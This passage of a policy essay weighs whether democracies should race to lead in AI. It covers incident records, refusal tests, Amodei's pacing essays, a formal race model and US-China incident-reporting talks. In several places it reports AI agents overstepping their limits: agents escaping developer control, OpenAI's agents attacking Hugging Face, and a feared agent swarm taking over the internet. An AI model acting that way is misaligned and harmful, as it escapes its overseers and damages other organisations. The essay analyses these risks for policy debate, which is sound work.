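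An agent can break into another company only if it is good enough at hacking, and Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. The higher number of incidents at American laboratories could therefore reflect stronger models as well as greater use of agents. If so, Chinese laboratories should have similar incidents once their models are as capable. If they report none then, either their controls are better or they are disclosing less.

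Reporting bias could be larger than either effect. A developer that had 80 incidents and disclosed only two would appear more than 13 times as safe as OpenAI, which has 27 reported incidents. Public incident counts are therefore almost useless for judging whether Chinese or American laboratories are safer. Reporting bias matters much less for refusal tests because outsiders can run the models themselves. The evidence that the tested Chinese models refused fewer dangerous requests is therefore much stronger than any evidence about incidents.

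Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible explanation | What to hold constant | What would point to regime type instead |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money and computing power available to the developer | Equally rich developers still differ by country |
| Open-weight release | How the developer releases the model | Chinese open-weight models refuse less often than American ones |
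| Capability | Performance on the same dangerous tasks | Equally capable models escape control at different rates |
| Reporting bias | Outside testers' access to models and records | The gap remains when testers count incidents themselves |

In the most useful study, independent testers would give Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability the same tasks in the same isolated environment and count escapes per thousand hours of operation. They would also need to examine each company's internal records, because a model's behaviour in a test does not show how carefully its developer supervises it. No government can currently compel companies in both countries to open those records.

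Even this study would compare only one autocracy, China, with one democracy, the United States. China's size, limited access to chips and censorship rules could all affect its developers. Adding other countries would help. The United Arab Emirates is a rich autocracy whose state-funded Falcon models are open-weight, and France is a democracy where Mistral also releases open-weight models. If Falcon resembled Mistral's models more than DeepSeek's after adjusting for capability, the difference between DeepSeek and American developers would seem to have more to do with China than with autocracy.

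## Does the evidence support the argument that democracies must win the AI race?

The accident record gives the argument little support. On that record, democracies may be slightly safer, but the risk added by a race could easily cancel so small an advantage. The better argument for a democratic lead is about repression and military power, where regime type matters more. Neither argument shows that democracies should build advanced AI as fast as they can.

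### Four premises

The race argument is the claim that democracies should develop advanced AI first because the outcome would be worse if an autocracy did. As an argument about accident risk, it needs four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever any one country does.
2. A democracy would run a lower risk of an accident than an autocracy would.
3. Democracies can win a lead and would spend it on safety.
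4. Pursuing the lead does not add more risk than it removes.

The history of reactors, laboratories and chemical plants can test only the argument's premise that democracies run lower risks. Democracies had a somewhat lower rate of very costly nuclear accidents, but chance could explain the difference, and laboratory accidents had much the same causes everywhere. Leading American AI models have refused more dangerous requests than Chinese ones, but funding and release policy may explain that difference. Democracies may run lower risks, but there is no good evidence that the gap is large, and it could shrink if a race made AI development more secret.

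Many critics of the race accept that someone will build advanced AI, although supporters of an international ban do not. How soon an autocracy could build it is a separate question. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under stricter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If China would need many years to catch up, American companies would have less reason to hurry.

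Faster American progress may also help China. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It says they collected these answers through thousands of fake accounts. Unless American companies can prevent this, each better American model gives Chinese developers a better model to copy.

### Repression and military domination

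Even if democracies and autocracies were equally likely to have an AI accident, the risk of deliberate repression and conquest could be a reason to want democracies to lead. Unlike accidents, repression and conquest need AI systems that do what their owners want. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit on their power. The military argument is that a lead in AI could become a lead in weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

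Regime type is more relevant here because elections, courts and a free press exist largely to restrain rulers. But these institutions mainly protect a country's own citizens. Foreigners cannot vote out a government that dominates them, so democracy protects less against domination abroad than against repression at home.

The argument also assumes that the leading democracy will still have working checks on its rulers when advanced AI arrives. American democracy scores have fallen sharply, and Amodei, too, worries that these checks could fail. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons because a drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

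In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes that it will obey the Chinese government. These are better understood as two possible futures. If developers cannot control advanced AI, everyone is in danger, and the winner's nationality matters only if it affects how carefully the winner proceeds. The argument that democracies must win is strongest if developers can control AI, because accidents are then less of a worry and it matters much more who gives the orders.

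### Anthropic's case for a lead, and for slowing down

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that government action could extend the American lead over China from several months to between 12 and 24 months. It wanted the United States to stop chip smuggling, cut off China's access to American chips in foreign data centres, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

Anthropic also warned that if Chinese laboratories were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei how his support for export controls fitted with the AI safety community's old warnings about racing, he similarly said that if the two countries were evenly matched, almost nothing would hold either of them back.

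By September, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted evaluators inside AI companies, and he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult. He also wanted democracies to seek agreements with autocracies, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

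The two positions are compatible, because export controls slow China down and give American companies time to be careful. But Bauschard reports that, under the essay's proposal, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic hoped to secure about that long a lead by 2028. A lead of several months would not give them that much time, and the dangerous swarm could arrive before export controls had lengthened that lead.

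The essay also claims that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", as Bauschard quotes it. But its main examples of those risks are incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not show that American companies are more careful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks autocracies must not build AI first. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

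In the November essay, Amodei also claims that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so careful developers can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. This matters for the race argument because, if even the most careful developers cannot yet make advanced AI safe, a careful winner is only slightly better than a careless one.

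### Is there a race, and what would winning mean?

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that "leading in AI" could mean having the best model, the most robots, the strongest cyber defences or the widest use in industry, and different countries could lead in each. A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. He argues that the advantage that matters is a specific one the other side cannot counter.

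Anthropic partly answers this by naming four areas of competition: the quality of models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the transition. It also accepts that the contest has no finish line, which leaves it unclear when democracies would be far enough ahead to slow down.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help create one. The guidance China's leadership issued in October 2026 fits his first point, since it was mostly about spreading AI through industry.

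Supporters of the race can reply that a government's plans may change quickly and that some Chinese companies openly aim to build AI that matches human intelligence. These are reasons to watch China closely and keep some advantage, but they are weaker reasons to accept extra accident risk now, because the danger of losing depends on how hard China is trying to win.

A large lead could also provoke conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach risks war and undermines a global safety framework. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. Both could be right at different times, because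 the effort to gain a lead gives the weaker side a reason to act early, while a secure lead may deter an attack.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. Teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

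A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, giving it less than a 20% chance of safe success. If it lets the leader win, the chance of safe success is 40%, but it values the leader's success half as much as its own, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would have a reason to undercut it.

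These figures show how the formula works and are not estimates for AI:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, doubling the lead reduces risk as much as halving the enmity does. This supports Anthropic's view that a clear leader can be more careful. It also supports critics' concern about hostile rhetoric, because a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity does not change the risk.

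Adding teams can increase the danger. In a version of the model where nobody knows any team's capability, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half when there are two teams and one-third when there are three. Adding the third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

Knowing how advanced a rival is can have the same effect. If the two teams could see each other's capabilities, the gap between them would average one-third, so the average risk would again be 67%. The model leaves out accidents and safety methods, so this result gives no reason to hide them.

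Several of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly:

- There is a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, companies lost control of agents without anyone having won.
- Safety work always slows a team down. In practice, a more reliable model may also be easier to sell.
- Teams cannot negotiate, and no government can impose a minimum standard on them.
- Capability comes from chance, so the model says nothing about what it costs to gain a lead.

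The model doesn't include regime type, so a democracy and an autocracy in the same position, with the same enmity, would choose the same level of safety. This does not prove that real governments behave this way, but it shows how competition could make them careless even if both wanted to avoid an accident.

### How much risk could a race add?

A simple calculation can test whether racing would reduce accident risk. Suppose it raises the chance that a democracy is first by d, but adds e to the risk of an accident whoever wins. Accident risk falls only if:

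d × (autocracy's risk − democracy's risk) > e

Suppose the risk of an accident is 12% if an autocracy is first and 10% if a democracy is. Racing raises a democracy's chance of being first from 60% to 90%, so d is 0.3. The overall risk without racing is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 12%, or 10.8%. If racing added no danger of its own, the risk would fall to 10.2%. Racing therefore reduces the overall risk only if e is less than the difference, 0.6 percentage points. If the pressure to move faster added one percentage point, the overall risk would be 11.2%, and racing would have made an accident more likely.

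The next table gives the limit on e, in percentage points, for other illustrative values.

| Gap between the two regimes' risks | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 points | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Someone who thinks an autocracy would be far more reckless than a democracy can therefore justify a good deal of extra risk. The historical record doesn't rule out such a large difference for AI, but it gives no particular reason to expect one.

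There is also a limit on d. If democracies already have a 90% chance of being first, racing can raise that chance by at most 0.1. With a gap of two percentage points, e can then be at most 0.2 percentage points. The further ahead democracies are, the less accident risk they can remove by going faster.

"Racing" covers two policies that may have different effects on e. Building faster probably adds risk, because companies have less time to test their models. Export controls slow the rival instead, and if they reduce the pressure on American companies, e could even be negative. Export controls would then lower accident risk even if the two regimes were equally careful. This is Anthropic's best argument about accidents, but it doesn't depend on democracy, because the benefit would come from having a clear leader, and an equally cautious autocracy with the same lead would provide it too.

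Including repression and domination can greatly change the answer. Suppose lasting domination would follow an autocracy's victory 25% of the time and a democracy's 5% of the time. With d at 0.3, racing would make domination 6 percentage points less likely, compared with the 0.6-point reduction in accident risk in the main example. Someone who considers domination half as bad as an accident would count the 6 points as 3, add the 0.6, and accept up to 3.6 points of extra accident risk from racing. Someone who considers it a tenth as bad would accept only 1.2. The disagreement about racing is therefore partly about values, and accident statistics alone cannot settle it.

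### Would democracies spend a lead on safety?

The United States already had a lead over China when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but a lead over China doesn't protect American companies from one another. In the race model, the lead that matters for OpenAI is its lead over its closest competitor, which may be Anthropic or Google. Export controls could double the American lead over China without changing the pressure OpenAI faces from that competitor.

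Amodei's proposal for companies in democracies to coordinate is meant to solve this problem, but it needs government support. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected the idea even though leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Congress remained divided, and major legislation seemed unlikely before a serious incident. The White House Accord later that month added voluntary safety commitments but did not limit the pace of development.

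Some commentators think slowing down would waste the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. This position is coherent if the main aim is military superiority. But a government that always considers its lead too valuable to give up any of it by slowing down cannot also justify winning that lead by promising extra safety.

Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and had begun working with the evaluators by November. A lead also gives a future government the option of slowing down, even if the present one refuses. A stronger test would be whether companies spend longer testing their models as the gap with China grows.

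### Cooperation between rivals

An agreement that makes both countries safer would reduce the risk of an accident whichever country is first. If it cut one country's accident risk from 12% to 11% and the other's from 10% to 9%, the overall risk would fall by one percentage point. In the main example, racing could reduce it by only 0.6 points, even if racing had no downsides. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and to verify.

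During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts considered such steps important for keeping problems from escalating.

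The two governments announced the channel in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Governments can also share only the incidents they know about, and the United States has no general federal law that makes developers report them, so its officials might learn of one from the news. Chinese officials may receive more reports but could withhold them to avoid embarrassment.

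Xi sounded more cautious than Trump at the summit. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control. This is weak evidence about what either government would do in a crisis, but it suggests that an autocracy need not be the less willing partner.

Chinese officials have been less receptive to Amodei's approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States wanted technological dominance. Chinese researchers objected that he wanted both cooperation and containment, and that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but rivals can restrict each other's weapons and still cooperate on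 safety.

Anthropic believes that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Nuclear diplomacy offers examples for and against this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the Americans had far more nuclear weapons. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation, Ryan (2026) objects that a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, and countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write.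 Ryan points out that rivals joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted inspections by the IAEA.

Ryan acknowledges the main counterargument, that biological and digital activities are much harder to inspect than nuclear ones. Negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. The Soviet Union had secretly violated the same convention for years, so a promise without verification would not have been enough. A coalition of democracies could start sooner, as Amodei suggests, but it would need China's participation to deal with an accident in China.

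Nuclear safety is a closer precedent than arms control, because every country with reactors wants to avoid accidents. Five months after Chernobyl, the IAEA's members adopted a convention that requires states to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The Soviet Union, China and the United States all joined, though it does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association whose engineers review one another's plants. Embedded evaluators could review AI companies in a similar way, but the companies would have to trust them with much more valuable secrets.

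These precedents also show how hard it is to strengthen a rule later. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements. The United States, also a democracy, blocked it, and in 2015 the members settled for a nonbinding declaration.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) offers an explanation that has little to do with regime type. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about its benefits and risks, and some have much more capacity to develop it than others. Each is reluctant to accept limits that might help its rivals, so early agreements are weak. Cooperation becomes easier as the technology matures, but by then governments and industries have adapted to the existing rules, so the rules may become more binding but their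 content changes little. The article supports this with two cases, nuclear power and synthetic biology, rather than a broad statistical test.

If the theory applies to AI, the first agreement between China and the United States could determine what later ones cover. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a more binding version might still cover only notification. In a November 2026 commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared list of tests for loss of control would be a modest start and would not require either country to reveal how its models work.
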